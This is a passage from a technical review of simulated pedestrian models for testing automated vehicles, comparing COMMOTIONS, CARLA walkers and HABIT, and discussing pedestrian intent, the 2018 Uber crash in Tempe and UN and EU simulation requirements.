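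Markkula and colleagues used 7,200 virtual reality trials with 60 people to choose between versions of the model. They then had 32 pairs of people meet as driver and pedestrian in linked simulators, for a total of 1,280 encounters. The model had not been fitted to these encounters, but it predicted well how often the pedestrian went first. Few pedestrian models have passed a test of this kind. However, the comparison did not cover how closely the two passed each other, which PET measures. The team had also discarded parameter values that tended to leave a road user standing still.

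*Using Models Based on Cognitive Theory to Predict Human Behavior in Traffic* (2023) notes that the model handles only two road users, on straight paths that cross at right angles. Markkula and colleagues themselves warn that realistic models for virtual tests in all kinds of traffic are "not within easy reach".

### Two pedestrians and two driving systems

In *Realistic adversarial scenario generation via human-like pedestrian model*, Wang, Dogar and colleagues (2026) paired each of the two pedestrian models with two driving systems, CARLA's built-in vehicle controller and Autoware. The pedestrian appeared at the zebra crossing when the car was 6, 10, 14 or 18 s away (the time to arrival, or TTA), and the team ran each pairing 20 times at each TTA. With COMMOTIONS, they simulated five individuals four times each to make up the 20 runs.

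| Measure | COMMOTIONS pedestrian | CARLA walker |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | None with either driving system | Several, mostly at 10 to 14 s |
| Pedestrian crossed first | About 10% at 6 s, rising to nearly 100% at 18 s | No clear trend; often even at 6 s with CARLA's controller |
| Braking harder than 2.5 m/s² | Under 20% of runs at every TTA; almost never with Autoware | Over 80% of runs at 6 s with CARLA's controller |
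| PET | Rose with TTA; almost never below 1.5 s | Varied widely; several below 1.5 s at 14 s |

CARLA's controller braked hard in more than 80% of runs with one pedestrian model and in fewer than 20% with the other, at the same speed and TTA. A company that tolerated hard braking in up to half of all encounters would reject the controller if it tested with the first model and accept it if it tested with the second.

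The COMMOTIONS pedestrians may be easier to deal with. At 6 s, about nine in ten let the car go first, so the car seldom had to brake for anyone. Wang and colleagues describe the smoother braking as more human-like, but they did not compare it with that of human drivers. They also have no recordings of real people in front of either driving system to show which result is closer to the truth.

The main evidence offered for the realism of COMMOTIONS pedestrians is that they accept long gaps more often than short ones, as people do. Any model with a spread of gap thresholds would do the same, including the five-phase social force model. The experiment shows that a simulated pedestrian who judges gaps is better than one who does not, but not that a tester needs the psychology in COMMOTIONS to get that benefit.

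The walker's collisions are also odd. The pedestrian starts 4 m from the middle of the car's lane and would reach it in about 3 s by walking straight there. A car 14 s away could hit the walker only if the walker arrived about 11 s later than that. CARLA can place its walkers only at its own navigation points, so they did not always start where the test required, and they may have waited or taken a detour. Wang and colleagues do not explain the delay. Some of the collisions may therefore result more from how CARLA routes its walkers than from the walkers' poor judgement of traffic.

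No collisions occurred with COMMOTIONS, but 80 collision-free runs with one driving system are still consistent with a true collision rate of up to about 3.7%. The rate could be even higher, because this figure assumes independent runs and the 80 runs involved at most 20 individuals, five at each TTA. If one person in ten tended to misjudge a 6 s gap, a sample of five would include none of them 59% of the time.

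The pedestrian from *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* did collide, in 7.5% of episodes compared with 23.3% for the CARLA walker. But it faced several lanes of traffic, whereas the COMMOTIONS pedestrian faced one car on an otherwise empty road.

### The worst moment for each individual

Wang and colleagues then searched for dangerous encounters without making the pedestrian behave strangely. Unlike adaptive stress testing, their search changes only when the pedestrian appears, and COMMOTIONS determines the pedestrian's behaviour after that. For each of 100 randomly drawn individuals, they looked for the TTA between 6 and 18 s that gave the lowest PET with CARLA's vehicle controller. They made 60 attempts per individual using Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results so far to choose the next value to try.

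Eight of the 100 individuals had a PET below 1.5 s, typically when the car was 6 to 10 s away. Even these eight did not pass close to the car every time. Some slow, cautious individuals had their lowest PET, about 4 s, when they appeared more than 15 s before the car.

The search can pick out a person who is nearly always safe, because someone with a 1 in 60 chance of a close pass on each attempt would have a 64% chance of at least one in 60 attempts. The 8% result therefore doesn't mean that 8% of encounters, or 8% of people, are dangerous. The search was meant to find useful test cases and did, although none was a collision. The lowest PET was 1.05 s, in which time a car at 30 km/h travels almost 9 m.

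### Tuning one braking distance

The dangerous cases can also help engineers improve a car. CARLA's controller makes an emergency stop when a pedestrian comes within a set distance. Wang and colleagues tuned this braking distance separately on three sets of eight encounters:

- the eight COMMOTIONS individuals with a PET below 1.5 s, each at their most dangerous TTA
- eight COMMOTIONS individuals at random TTAs
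- eight encounters with the adversarial jaywalker, which may dash, freeze or turn back, also at random TTAs.

A braking distance qualified only if every encounter in the set had a PET of at least 1.5 s and no braking above 2.5 m/s². The program searched the qualifying distances for the one that delayed the car least. The team then tested all the controllers on the 100 individuals from the search, using each individual's most dangerous TTA.

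| Controller | Mean PET | Minimum PET | Runs with hard braking | Average time lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 2.48 s | 1.05 s | 83% | 0.12 s |
| Tuned on low-PET COMMOTIONS cases | 4.96 s | 1.80 s | 17% | 0.05 s |
| Tuned on random COMMOTIONS cases | 5.32 s | 1.23 s | 11% | 0.04 s |
| Tuned on the jaywalker | 5.52 s | 1.62 s | 38% | 0.25 s |

Tuning on the jaywalker made the car overcautious because a single bad encounter rules out a braking distance, so the most awkward jaywalker in the set determines the result. According to Wang and colleagues, the jaywalker's exaggerated behaviour pushed the program towards a much longer distance. The car then uses that distance for everyone, including people who would have waited or cleared the lane in good time. It probably makes emergency stops for some of them, which would explain why the more cautious car brakes hard more often than the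 other two tuned versions.

However, passengers would hardly notice the average loss of 0.25 s, even though it is five times the loss of the car tuned on the low-PET cases. Stopping from 30 km/h at 2.5 m/s² and immediately speeding up again at the same rate adds 3.3 s to the trip, so the average loss is equivalent to one such stop in 13 encounters.

The two sets with random TTAs give the fairer comparison of the pedestrian models, because the low-PET set also benefited from the search. Tuning on random COMMOTIONS pedestrians gave a smoother and faster car, but its minimum PET of 1.23 s was below the limit. Tuning on the jaywalker, the less realistic pedestrian, kept all 100 encounters above the limit and so gave the safer car by this measure. The search was also worth the effort, since tuning on the low-PET cases raised the minimum to 1.80 s with only slightly more hard braking than tuning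 on random ones.

The scoring favoured the controllers tuned on COMMOTIONS. All four controllers were tested on the same 100 COMMOTIONS cases, and the low-PET tuning set came from these cases. The controller with the best minimum PET had therefore been tuned on the eight most dangerous encounters in its test, while the controller tuned on the jaywalker was tested against a pedestrian model not used in its tuning. Wang and colleagues did not report the reverse test of the COMMOTIONS-tuned controllers against the jaywalker. A fair comparison would use new individuals from both models or, better still, recordings of people whom neither model was built to imitate.

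Chance may also explain part of the improvement over the default controller. Wang and colleagues chose each TTA because it had produced that individual's lowest PET with the default controller. Since the pedestrians behave partly at random, PET would tend to rise in a second run even with the same controller. They do not say whether they reran the default controller for the final comparison. If they reused the original minimum values, tuning did not cause all of the rise in mean PET from 2.48 s to 4.96 s.

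The study is a proof of concept, with one pedestrian, one car and one adjustable setting. But it shows that the same car drives differently when engineers tune it against different pedestrian models.

### Recorded human motion in CARLA

In *HABIT*, Ramesh, Azer and Flohr (2025) tried to make pedestrians more realistic by giving them the body movements of real people. They started with about 30,000 recordings of everyday activities, narrowed these to 5,108 with a keyword search for walking and similar movements, and kept 4,730 after a visual check. They then transferred these movements to CARLA's pedestrians. Their benchmark has 110 routes, each with 30 vehicles, 20 pedestrians with varied behaviour and 10 more in the background.

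A HABIT pedestrian stands at the roadside, perhaps gesturing or looking around, until a trigger, such as the car's approach, starts a recorded movement. The pedestrian may then cross, start to cross without finishing, or do something else. The program steers pedestrians around walls and parked cars but lets them collide with moving vehicles. The recordings, which were not made for traffic research, reproduce human body movement but not the human decision to cross. Once pedestrians set off, they do not react to the car. In this respect, HABIT is more like Euro NCAP's dummy than like COMMOTIONS.

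Ramesh and colleagues tested three driving systems that use neural networks to turn sensor data into a driving plan. They also ran one of these systems, InterFuser, in two other versions of the test, one where every pedestrian stood still and one where they all crossed from the left.

| Driving system | Collisions per km | Risk of serious injury | Share of braking that was unnecessary |
|---|---|---|---|
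| InterFuser | 5.24 | 10.96% | 33% |
| TransFuser | 7.43 | 12.94% | 12% |
| BEVDriver | 7.19 | 12.35% | Not measured |
| InterFuser, everyone stands still | 0.16 | 8.40% | 64% |
| InterFuser, everyone crosses from the left | 8.35 | 12.19% | 9% |

On the CARLA Leaderboard, a public ranking of driving systems, the three systems had zero or nearly zero collisions per kilometre. With HABIT's pedestrians, InterFuser had a collision every 190 m on average. The two special versions help explain why. InterFuser once stopped for 12 s because of a person who was only standing there, and it tended to predict that people coming from the left would walk back to the left. Ramesh and colleagues trace this prediction error to unbalanced training data. Engineers can fix these specific faults, which the Leaderboard's simpler pedestrians had not revealed.

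The collision rates are harder to interpret. HABIT changes the number of pedestrians, their positions and the timing of their crossings as well as their body movements, so comparing its results with the Leaderboard's does not isolate the effect of human motion. Measuring that effect would require repeating the same crossings at the same moments with CARLA's standard walking animation. Ramesh and colleagues also do not separate avoidable collisions from unavoidable ones, although a pedestrian whose crossing is triggered by a nearby car may leave it too little time to stop.

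The injury figures come from a formula based on impact speed. If v is the speed in metres per second,

risk of serious injury = 1 / (1 + exp(3.164 − 0.288v))

The average risks of 11% to 13% for the three systems correspond to impacts at about 3.7 to 4.4 m/s. But the formula gives a risk of 4% at zero speed, so part of each average does not depend on the car's speed. The risk rises to 43% at 10 m/s, but a test that counts collisions without weighting them by speed would count that impact the same as a low-speed one.

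The measure of unnecessary braking also has a weakness. It treats braking as a mistake whenever no pedestrian crosses, even when the car slows for someone who seems about to step out, which many drivers would consider careful driving.

### What regulators and companies ask of simulation

In June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving, which require the vehicle to drive at least as well as a competent human. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must demonstrate safety through simulation, track tests and real-world trials, and their virtual tools must meet strict credibility criteria.

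*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, explains that the draft relied on a manufacturer's overall case for safety instead of explicit performance figures. A manufacturer therefore has to argue that its tests, including the simulated ones, are good enough, rather than just point to a prescribed PET or collision rate.

An amendment from the same month, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), requires manufacturers to document the scope of each simulation toolchain and identify its limitations. If the toolchain includes simulated pedestrians, useful documentation would cover whether they react to the car, whether they can change their minds after setting off, and which recordings support their behaviour. Draft UN guidance discusses how to establish a simulation's credibility but, according to GlobalAutoRegs, introduces no new obligations. One part of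 the package, UN Regulation No. 185, takes effect in January 2027, according to *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, an article by Foretellix, which sells testing tools.

The European Union's approval rules, Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426, list three pedestrian events: crossing on a crosswalk, crossing elsewhere, and walking along the pavement or shoulder. To turn such an event into a test, a manufacturer has to choose values such as a walking speed or a gap threshold. It must support these assumptions with evidence, for example from data collection, accident research or studies of realistic driving behaviour. In critical scenarios, the values should cover what is reasonably foreseeable, even if no database contains them yet. A manufacturer could therefore model a pedestrian who is more reckless than anyone in the recordings, but one who chases the car would be hard to justify as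 reasonably foreseeable.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481*, the March 2026 amendment, kept this requirement and added rules for automated valet parking. A car that parks itself may drive at no more than 30 km/h and must avoid all collisions with road users who cross its path ahead. The approval authority sets the pass/fail criteria.

Companies still have no agreed way to decide when such evidence is sufficient. Song and colleagues interviewed nine practitioners, who use collisions, scenario coverage, success rates, human interventions and comfort, among other measures. Some also rely on engineering experience when it is unclear whether they have tested enough, and two said that time and resources can limit how much they test. An engineering manager warned that critical scenarios generated by optimisation or AI can stop being representative of real driving. None of the nine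 described an established method for judging when scenarios are realistic enough.

The interviewees agreed that realism depends on the purpose of the test. A simulator can be good enough for testing how a car plans its movements but unsuitable for testing whether the car recognises its surroundings. Similarly, a COMMOTIONS pedestrian with stiff, repetitive leg movements may be adequate for testing a planner that receives only positions and speeds, while HABIT's recorded movements matter more for software that has to recognise a person from camera images.

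## Where assumptions about what the pedestrian intends fail

Almost all the models described so far give the pedestrian a known destination across the road and assume that the pedestrian wants to reach it. They differ in when the pedestrian starts to cross and how fast. Rasouli, Kotseruba and colleagues (2019), in *PIE*, point out the same assumption in earlier programs for predicting pedestrians, which predicted only when a person would cross and whether they would cross in front of the vehicle.

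In a social force model, the desired velocity contains the assumption about what the pedestrian intends. If that velocity points across the road, the driving force pulls the pedestrian to the far side, and a rule about gaps can only delay the crossing. A tester can keep the pedestrian from crossing by putting the destination on the near pavement or setting the desired speed to zero, but has to make that choice for each pedestrian because the forces do not explain why anyone would want to cross.

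In a Markov decision process, the rewards determine what the pedestrian is assumed to intend. Each training episode in *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* starts with the pedestrian at one end of a crosswalk and gives a reward of 40 points for reaching the other end. Removing that reward would still not produce a pedestrian who is content to stay. Standing at the kerb for the full 60 s would lose 12 points in time penalties, while crossing would stop the penalties and earn 5 points for progress. The pedestrian also moves only forwards or backwards along the crosswalk, and so cannot walk away down the pavement.

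The 10.2% of episodes in which this pedestrian did not cross therefore represent people who wanted to cross but ran out of time, rather than people who did not want to cross.

### People at the kerb who are not going to cross

Rasouli and colleagues recorded over six hours of daytime driving in central Toronto and labelled 1,842 people near the road who might interact with the car. For each person, they cut a short clip that ended before the outcome was clear. Five people in a laboratory and ten online then judged whether the person wanted to cross.

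According to these judgements, 430 people (23%) did not intend to cross. Another 898 (49%) wanted to cross but did not do so in front of the car, and 512 (28%) wanted to cross and did. York University's *Pedestrian Intention Estimation (PIE) Dataset* page gives slightly different counts but almost the same shares.

Nobody asked the pedestrians what they intended, so the 23% is an estimate. The raters agreed closely, but they could have made the same mistakes. They had the most trouble with people who were looking at a phone, talking to someone or standing at a bus stop near a crossing. A person waiting for a bus may step into the road to look for it, which can look like starting to cross.

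If the estimate is roughly right, a test in which everyone wants to cross leaves out nearly a quarter of the people a car would pass near the kerb in such a place. The test therefore hides the delays that excessive caution can cause. If a car stops for everyone at the kerb and waits until they have crossed, every stop in the test helps somebody and the wait normally ends. But the same car could also stop for people waiting for a bus, and stay there until the bus came.

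A stop from 30 km/h at the gentle braking rate used earlier delays the car by about 3.3 s, even if it sets off again at once. For 100 people like those in Toronto, the car would make 23 needless stops and lose at least 76 s. A test in which every pedestrian crosses would not measure this delay, and a car that correctly drove past the 23 people who do not cross would get no credit. *PSI* (2021), which introduced a dataset of pedestrians filmed from cars, notes that these encounters also affect people's trust in and acceptance of automated vehicles.

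HABIT, the benchmark with recorded human movements, is the clearest exception among the tests described earlier, because some of its pedestrians stand at the roadside and never cross. The CARLA walker is a partial exception, because the setting that limits how many walkers may cross keeps some of them out of the road but does not make them linger at the kerb as if they might step off.

### People who change their minds

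Muktadir describes a video from a later version of the PSI dataset in which a person walks along a lane of a four-lane, one-way road while a car travels at about 20 mph in the next lane. The person first moves towards the car's lane, and half of the annotators expect a crossing, 10% do not, and 40% are unsure. The person then moves away, and all the annotators expect no crossing. Moments later, the person turns sharply and crosses in front of the car.

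In another of Muktadir's examples, two people jog into the road and stop. One runs on, narrowly misses a vehicle in the next lane and turns round. Both then go back to where they started. In a third example, a child runs into a four-way intersection, changes destination twice and returns to the starting point.

The Aalto pedestrian, Muktadir's jaywalker and the pedestrians in the shared-space model by Prédhumeau and colleagues can all step back or retreat, and the Aalto pedestrian can also cross lane by lane. Pedestrians in the five-phase model by Yang and colleagues cannot step back, retreat or cross lane by lane.

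In all the models that allow a retreat, the pedestrian retreats because of the car, keeps the same destination, and tries again once the danger has passed. A person who remembers something left at home walks away for good. Tests with these models cannot reveal the mistake of a car that keeps waiting for that person to try again. Muktadir's design for the jaywalker includes deliberate changes of destination and temporary destinations such as a traffic island, but the version that ran in CARLA had a single final destination.

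Running more simulations will not reveal a behaviour that the pedestrian model cannot produce. Muktadir observes that a model in which pedestrians cannot retreat in the middle of the road will not produce a single retreat, even in millions of scenarios.

The person in the PSI video is probably unusual. In Toronto, only two people, about 0.4% of those who crossed, did so after the raters had judged that they did not want to. But the raters could judge only once per clip, so the count does not show how often people changed their minds before or after that judgment.

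### Other places and other errands

The Aalto team trained and tested its pedestrian only at marked crosswalks and lists jaywalking among the situations it has not covered. This omission is large because Muktadir attributes about 73% of pedestrian accidents to people crossing between intersections. Social force models are more flexible because a pedestrian's destination can be anywhere. Muktadir's jaywalker and the pedestrian in the five-phase model can both cross a road without markings, and some pedestrians in the joint-training study by Aryan and colleagues can leave the crosswalk, but all of them are still trying to reach the other side of the road.

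Some people in the road are not trying to cross it. Muktadir and colleagues catalogued pedestrian behaviour in dashcam videos and driving datasets. Their list includes getting into a car from the traffic side, unloading a van, changing a tyre, picking up a dropped object, and walking along a lane for several seconds with no sign of wanting to cross. Muktadir found no simulation model of how people behave around parked vehicles.

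The existing models would make it hard to simulate a pedestrian who is walking to a car to get in. In a social force model, a car repels pedestrians, so someone whose destination is the driver's door may stop short of it unless the tester switches off the force for that car. The Aalto pedestrian is penalized for near misses, which would discourage it from getting into a car.

RePed, a later model by Muktadir, avoids the problem by reproducing a person's recorded path instead of modelling their intentions. It stores the path as a series of points, each defined by its lane and its position relative to the car. When the tested car speeds up or changes lane, the program moves the points to match. RePed can therefore reproduce the person who wandered along the road without assuming what that person wanted. However, the car cannot avoid the event by driving differently beforehand, because the event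 moves with it. The test can show how the software handles that behaviour, but not how often the software would encounter it.

### What the driving software expected in Tempe

In March 2018, an automated test car operated by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. The nearest crosswalk was 380 feet (116 m) away. The wrong assumption was in the vehicle's software rather than in a simulated pedestrian, and the crash shows what can happen when software poorly predicts where people may want to go.

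The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed how the software had predicted her path. The software classified each object, then predicted its path from the usual goal for that class and the object's earlier movement. It predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along the lane. It gave unknown objects no goal and treated them as stationary. Pedestrians away from a crosswalk also had no explicit goal, but the software might still predict a crossing from their speed if it kept classifying them as pedestrians.

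The automated driving system in the Uber test vehicle that struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed its classification of her, it also discarded the record of her earlier movement, which would have shown that she was crossing.

| Time before impact | Classified as | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | None |
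| 5.2 s | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 1.5 s | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 s | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The car could have stopped in time if its software had predicted her path correctly. At 3.9 s before impact, it was 243 feet (74 m) away and travelling at 20 m/s. The software could brake at up to 7 m/s² and increase braking by no more than 5 m/s² each second, so the car needed about 42 m to stop. By the time the software detected the danger, 1.2 s before impact, the car was only about 22 m away, too close to stop within those limits. The software then held back the brakes for one second, as designed, to guard against false alarms. The car hit her at 39 mph (17 m/s).

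According to the NTSB, the software was not designed to account for jaywalking pedestrians. Euronews (2019) reported that Uber had since changed its programming to recognise them. The software was one of several causes. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the human operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It also found that Uber's failings in safety management and the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk contributed to the crash.

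A simulation in which people cross only at crosswalks could not have exposed this fault. Moving the pedestrian away from the crosswalk might not have exposed it either, because many simulations give the driving software a correct label for every road user, and this software might have predicted the crossing from her speed if it had labeled her a pedestrian. The test would probably also have needed simulated sensors and a person pushing a bicycle.

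### Intent as a hidden variable

One way to handle this is to treat the pedestrian's intention as unknown. The car's software can keep a list of possible intentions, give each a probability and update the probabilities as the person moves. The intention is then a hidden variable in a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP).

Suppose that 77% of people near the kerb want to cross, as in the Toronto judgements. The car sees someone standing still and looking at a phone. Suppose also that 20% of people who want to cross do this, compared with 80% of people who do not. The probability that this person wants to cross is then

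0.77 × 0.2 / (0.77 × 0.2 + 0.23 × 0.8) = 46%

If the engineers had set the car's starting probability that a pedestrian intends to cross from a simulation in which everybody crosses, it would be 100%, and the car could not lower it however long the pedestrian stood still. Giving every simulated pedestrian the same fixed goal can therefore leave the car unable to revise its estimate of what a pedestrian intends.

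*Intention-Aware Pedestrian Avoidance* (Bandyopadhyay, Jie and colleagues, 2013) describes a planner that infers what pedestrians intend and reports running it on a real vehicle at a campus crossing in Singapore. The planner handled several pedestrians at once, including jaywalkers. It assumes that its set of possible intentions is complete, so it can infer only the intentions its designers included.

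Hsu and colleagues use a narrower hidden variable, which records only whether the pedestrian means to cross before or after the car. Their planner also starts only after a simpler check finds that someone is heading for the crossing, which excludes people who are standing still. They tested it in 46 runs with a real car and a dummy mounted on a remote-controlled vehicle. The operators always meant to send the dummy across, either before or after the car, so the trials did not include a pedestrian who had no wish to cross.

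*Social-Aware Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Coupled Decision-Making and Behavior Planning* (Dang, 2026) uses virtual-reality experiments to develop a formula that infers crossing intention from the movement of the pedestrian and the car. In the decision model, however, the car updates its estimate of how rationally the pedestrian is behaving, which is different from where the pedestrian wants to go. The simulated pedestrians in the shared spaces still follow a force towards a goal.

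Inferring intention is also difficult. The program that Rasouli and colleagues trained on the Toronto recordings was right 79% of the time. A program that always predicted "wants to cross" would be right for 77% of the people in the dataset, although that share may differ in the test set.

All these programs help a vehicle to plan, but a tester could also use hidden intentions to simulate pedestrians. The simulator would draw an intention for each pedestrian, hide it from the system under test and sometimes change it during the run. Some pedestrians would then never cross, and others would give up halfway. The tester would need a probability for each intention and each change, but the planners are little use as a source for these. Hsu and colleagues, for example, chose their probabilities by hand.

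### How common each type of pedestrian is

Another reply is to simulate different types of pedestrians. Hsu and colleagues model a reckless type and a cautious one, Muktadir's jaywalker has four levels of risk, and Aryan and colleagues give each pedestrian a hidden trait that affects jaywalking. These types differ in how boldly or where they cross, but every pedestrian still has a destination to reach.

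Muktadir's 12 "archetypes" include the wanderer who walks along the lanes, the indecisive pedestrian, the child who does not know the rules, and the person busy with a parked vehicle. Each combines behaviours seen in real recordings, so a tester who uses them is less likely to invent an impossible pedestrian.

The recordings do not show how common these people are. Many come from dashcam compilations on YouTube, which leave out pedestrians who wait for a gap and cross normally. Accident statistics have a different bias. Muktadir cites a US government figure that about 31% of the pedestrians killed in 2021 had a blood alcohol level of at least 0.08 g/dL. Drunk pedestrians are more likely to be killed, so a simulation in which 31% of pedestrians are drunk would probably contain far too many of them.

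Using the wrong mix of pedestrian types matters little when a simulation is used to find faults. If a car hits a wanderer, engineers can examine the problem however rare wanderers are. But the mix does matter for estimating a collision rate. Suppose a car hits one in 1,000 wanderers and one in a million other pedestrians. It would have about 11 collisions per million encounters if 1% of pedestrians were wanderers, but only about two if 0.1% were.

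A tester can therefore run many encounters with each type, keep the results separate, and then weight them by how common each type is on the roads where the car will drive. The Toronto study provides a rough weight for people who do not want to cross, at least in the centre of one city in daylight. Muktadir's videos provide no weight for someone who wanders along a lane or unloads a van, so a tester can use those types to look for faults but not to estimate how many people the faults would injure.

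## Where assumptions about the pedestrian's response to the vehicle fail

A pedestrian who wants to cross has to notice the car, judge what it is doing and react in time. In social force models, the car repels every pedestrian within a short range, whether or not they would have noticed it, including someone reading a phone. In a Markov decision process, the state usually includes the car's position, so the pedestrian always has that information. Exceptions include the "childlike" pedestrians of Jan, Kleen and Berns, who ignore traffic, and the latest Leeds model, in which a pedestrian who looks away sees the car less accurately.

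Most pedestrians check for traffic, but not equally well. *Agreeing to Cross* (2017) reports that pedestrians in its recordings used some form of non-verbal communication in more than 90% of cases, mostly by looking towards the traffic. Before crossing, they looked fully 328 times and glanced briefly 37 times. A simulated test in which every pedestrian notices the vehicle leaves out people who only glance and people who do not look at all.

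### How an alert pedestrian hides a fault

Suppose that a car is travelling at 10 m/s in a 3.2 m lane and is 15 m away when a pedestrian steps into the lane at 1.4 m/s. The car is 1.8 m wide and can brake at 7 m/s². Sound software brakes after 0.5 s and stops about 3 m short of the pedestrian. A faulty version takes a full second to react. It then has only 5 m left, and the car reaches the crossing point after 1.65 s, still moving at

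√(10² − 2 × 7 × 5) = 5.5 m/s

Whether the fault causes a collision depends on the pedestrian.

| Pedestrian | Movement | Result with the faulty software |
|---|---|---|
| Does not notice the car | Keeps walking at 1.4 m/s and is 2.3 m into the lane when the car arrives | Collision at 5.5 m/s |
| Speeds up | Walks at 2.1 m/s and leaves the car's path after 1.3 s | Near miss, by about a third of a second |
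| Steps back | Notices the car after 0.5 s, retreats at 2 m/s and is out of the road after 0.85 s | No collision, and the car has not yet started to brake |

The 2.1 m/s is the distance left in the lane divided by the car's time to arrival (TTA), a rule from the five-phase model by Yang and colleagues. The retreat speed is that of the Aalto pedestrian. With either pedestrian, both versions of the software finish the test without a collision. If the pedestrian sped up, a short post-encroachment time (PET) would still reveal the fault. If the pedestrian stepped back, they would never pass the conflict point, so there would be no PET to measure, and the tester would have to notice from the log that the software was slow to brake.

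Real pedestrians also save themselves in this way, so a model can include this behavior, but it is a mistake to give it to every pedestrian. In *Modelling the Behaviour of Automated Vehicles when Interacting with Pedestrians in Jaywalking*, Orfanou, Vlahogianni and Yannis make a similar objection to geometric models of pedestrian movement, which produce collision-free paths and assume that everyone reasons about avoiding collisions in the same way.

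Recordings of near misses do not solve the problem, because they leave out most of the people who failed to react. If neither the driver nor the pedestrian reacts in time, they collide, so the encounter is not recorded as a near miss. Pu and colleagues trained their simulated pedestrian on near misses, and in the encounters they generated, over 60% of pedestrians yielded when the vehicle was less than 5 m away and had an initial speed above 2.5 m/s. That rate may be realistic for people who have seen the vehicle, but it does not show how many fail to see it.

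The problem is worse if engineers also train the driving software with these pedestrians. *Interaction-aware Decision-making for Automated Vehicles using Social Value Orientation* (Crosato, Shum and colleagues, 2022) models the pedestrian by combining social forces with a gap rule. The car learns how its acceleration affects the pedestrian's decision, and can use this to encourage or discourage a crossing. The paper reports that the pedestrian stayed safe in simulation, but on a real road, speeding up to discourage a crossing works only if the pedestrian is watching.

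A simple remedy is to run each encounter twice, with the pedestrian's response to the car switched on and then off. This shows how the driving software performs when the pedestrian does not react to the car, but not how often that would happen. A doctoral thesis by Tian suggests that distracted pedestrians may adjust their attention to the road according to the traffic, for example the size of the gaps. If so, a simulator that makes a fixed share of pedestrians inattentive at every gap would put too many of them in front of close cars.

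### Faster cars and shorter gaps

People who do look at the car cannot judge its time to arrival (TTA) exactly. In a Leeds experiment, 60 people stood in a room with a road projected on its walls and floor, and decided whether to cross between two cars. The cars drove at 25, 30 or 35 mph, 2 to 5 s apart. People accepted longer gaps more often, as expected, but they also accepted the same time gap more often when the cars were faster.

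*Deconstructing Pedestrian Crossing Decision-making in Interactions with Continuous Traffic* explains this by visual looming, the rate at which the car's image grows in the pedestrian's eye. For a car of width w at distance Z and speed v, this rate is

looming = w × v / (Z² + w²/4)

At a distance of more than a few metres, the w²/4 hardly matters. Since Z is v × TTA, the formula then becomes approximately

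looming = w / (v × TTA²)

At the same TTA, a faster car looms less because it is further away. The model uses a logistic curve to convert looming into a probability of crossing. Its predictions differed from the observed crossing shares by about 5 percentage points on average. The figures below are calculated from its fitted coefficients and the cars' width of 1.95 m.

| Speed of the cars | Distance at a 3 s gap | People who accept a 3 s gap | Gap that half of people accept |
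|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph (11.2 m/s) | 34 m | 18% | 4.3 s |
| 30 mph (13.4 m/s) | 40 m | 25% | 3.9 s |
| 35 mph (15.6 m/s) | 47 m | 31% | 3.6 s |

Under a rule based on exact time gaps, the same share of pedestrians steps out in front of all three cars. If a tester sets the rule from observations at 25 mph and then runs the test at 35 mph, 18% of the simulated pedestrians accept a 3 s gap, when 31% of real pedestrians would. The test then leaves out about two in five of the people who would step out, at a speed where the car needs almost twice the braking distance.

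Tian, Markkula and Wei (2022) note in *Explaining Unsafe Pedestrian Road Crossing Behaviours Using a Psychophysics-based Gap Acceptance Model* that earlier studies had also repeatedly found this effect, and that it may make crossing less safe. The exact percentages may not apply to other people, because Markkula and colleagues report that the participants were 19 to 36 years old.

The Leeds group's looming model includes the effect in its formula, while in the group's models with noisy vision it emerges from errors in judging distance and speed. The looming model is easier to use in a test because it needs no training. Its simulation tool samples a decision and a starting time for each gap, then moves the pedestrian across using ordinary social forces. The tool also reproduces the finding that people start sooner when they accept a gap with more looming. *Modeling Pedestrian Crossing Behavior*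 cites evidence that people also walk faster when they accept shorter gaps.

A second experiment, with continuous traffic at 30 mph, casts doubt on another common assumption, that people grow bolder as they wait. In one sequence of cars with three consecutive 3 s gaps, 27.9% of people accepted the first, 10.5% the second and 8.1% the third. Part of the drop must be because the boldest people had already crossed. But the model fitted the data better when its pedestrians were reluctant to accept a gap no safer than one they had already refused. A review of earlier studies also found too little evidence that risk-taking increases steadily with waiting time. Simulated pedestrians who become impatient at a fixed rate may therefore misrepresent many of the people still at the kerb after a long wait.

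### What people read into a car that slows down

When a car brakes for a pedestrian, the effect of speed tends to reverse. Wang and colleagues summarise experiments in which people took a low speed as a sign that the car was yielding, especially when it was close. People also crossed more readily if the car stopped further from the crossing, as though the driver had exaggerated the stop to show they were yielding. Tian's thesis reports that, early in an encounter, people tended to take low speed as a signal to cross.

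A rule based on an exact time gap misses the signal that a car is braking to let the pedestrian cross. The time gap to a steadily braking car shrinks at first, so under the rule the early part of the stop counts as a growing danger.

It is less clear how early pedestrians act on a car's deceleration. In Lee (2024), *Hello, is it me you're stopping for?*, 30 people wearing virtual-reality headsets could tell from a car's movement what its deceleration meant, and crossed more often when it was yielding to them. But in *Not all explicit cues help communicate* (2024), more than 90% of participants who faced a yielding car waited until it had stopped or nearly stopped. When the car did not yield, 92.13% let it pass. In 118 of 3,000 trials, however, people decided to cross just after the car appeared, before it had shown whether it would yield.

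These results suggest that some people go early because the car is far away and others wait until they are almost certain. A single threshold cannot produce both groups, and a model in which everyone sets off as soon as the car starts to brake would also be wrong. As a compromise, Crosato and colleagues give their simulated pedestrian a willingness to cross between 0 and 1, which depends on its time advantage over the car and the acceleration it perceives. This value changes gradually, so brief braking affects it less than a sustained stop.

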